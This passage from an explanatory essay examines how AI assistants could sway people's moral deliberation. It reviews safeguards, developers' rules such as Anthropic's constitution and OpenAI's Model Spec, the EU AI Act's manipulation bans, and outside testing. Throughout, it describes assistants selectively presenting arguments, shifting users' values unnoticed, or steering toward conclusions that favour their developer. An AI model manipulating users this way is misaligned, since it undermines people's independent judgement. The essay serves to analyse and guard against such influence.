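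Changes in ratings are more useful here than people's own explanations, since participants in the advice experiments were poor judges of what had influenced them. But a form can't detect whether an assistant has changed how people see the considerations themselves. For example, someone who has heard only slanted evidence about pigs will give ratings that are fully consistent with their ranking. Filling in the form twice might take 20 minutes per question, which makes it one of the quickest safeguards.

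Making decisions reversible limits the damage when all these checks fail. A temporary law on farming could expire after three years unless a new group of people, using different assistants, votes to renew it. But people must then deliberate again each time, and those who would benefit from a permanent decision have to wait for it. Competitors who aren't waiting might act first. Some decisions, such as launching ships that nobody can call back, can't be made reversible.

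People may also never want to reverse a decision, even when the rules allow it. If an assistant has changed their values, they may happily vote for renewal every time. The few people who kept their earlier views, or who never used the assistant, would then be the most likely to object, which is another reason to keep a group without AI.

### The rules developers set for their own models

Most people who use AI for moral questions today have none of these safeguards. They rely mainly on the rules that developers write for their models.

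Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy by offering balanced perspectives, being wary of promoting its own views, and encouraging independent thinking, and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and good arguments. One reason is that an assistant that nudges millions of people towards its views can affect society far more than one person can. Anthropic also suggests that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This is a good test for deliberate manipulation, but it would work less well for a model that selects arguments unfairly without any sign that it is doing so. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

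OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. One of the document's five core values is now human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By default, models should approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one on a guess that they would like to hear it.

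The new Spec also addresses the kind of prediction that worried Torges. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants models to consider what users might think after reflection, and to raise points that could help them reflect. But a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made." OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. Most people would agree on what the model should mention there, but they would agree much less if the user were wondering whether to eat meat, and the model's choice could sway a suggestible person either way. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

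These rules can change quickly. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* discusses. A model that followed it strictly would not have talked people out of conspiracy theories unless they asked. The next major version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, instead told models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. The later rules are arguably better, since they leave room for honest argument. But OpenAI made these changes itself, and it could make worse ones in the same way.

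The basic weakness of documents like OpenAI's Model Spec is that the companies that write the rules limiting their models' influence also train the models, interpret the rules and profit from the results. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues against training models on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions very broadly. Yet deciding what counts as an objective answer about eating meat, for example, already involves some moral judgement. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec. The company still makes the final decision, and it says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

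Anthropic faces the same difficulty. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the constitution explains little about how the company uses it in training. The constitution also leaves open what should happen when Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to being a source people can trust. Questions about AI companies are an obvious place to look for such conflicts. Hewitt and colleagues say that the most worrying differences from a poll may be those that benefit the company whose model is tested. DeliberationBench could help to find these differences, since half of its topics concern chatbots. But its data on those topics come from a forum named after Meta, which makes one of the six models. A poll with no link to a developer would be a better standard.

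### What European law prohibits

Laws can restrict developers in ways they would not choose themselves. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation. A system falls under the main ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
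- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour substantially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads someone to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation, when this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

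The main ban can apply without proof that the developer meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. But it does not cover most of the influence that matters for moral deliberation. Suppose an assistant presents ten true arguments against eating meat and leaves out the best ones on the other side, and its user becomes a vegetarian. A court would first have to decide whether the selection was purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Even if it was, the user could probably still make an informed decision about what to eat, and giving up meat would rarely cause significant harm. If the assistant changed only what the user believed, there might be no decision for a court to examine.

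The harm condition is especially hard to apply to disputed values. People who think factory farming is a moral disaster would say that an assistant defending it causes enormous harm, while others would say the same about an assistant whose arguments against it put farmers out of work. A court that settled this would be taking a side in the deliberation. There is still good reason to keep the law narrow, since a ban on all persuasive AI would also stop models from correcting dangerous false beliefs.

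Outside researchers can test for influence that the law doesn't prohibit. Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest adding DeliberationBench results to model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, but developers would then be reporting on themselves again. Independent groups could instead run the random-assignment test on commercial models. They would instruct the models to lean in opposite directions and publish how far users' conclusions diverged. This would require only ordinary access to the models and enough participants, though a new model might be released before the groups finished.
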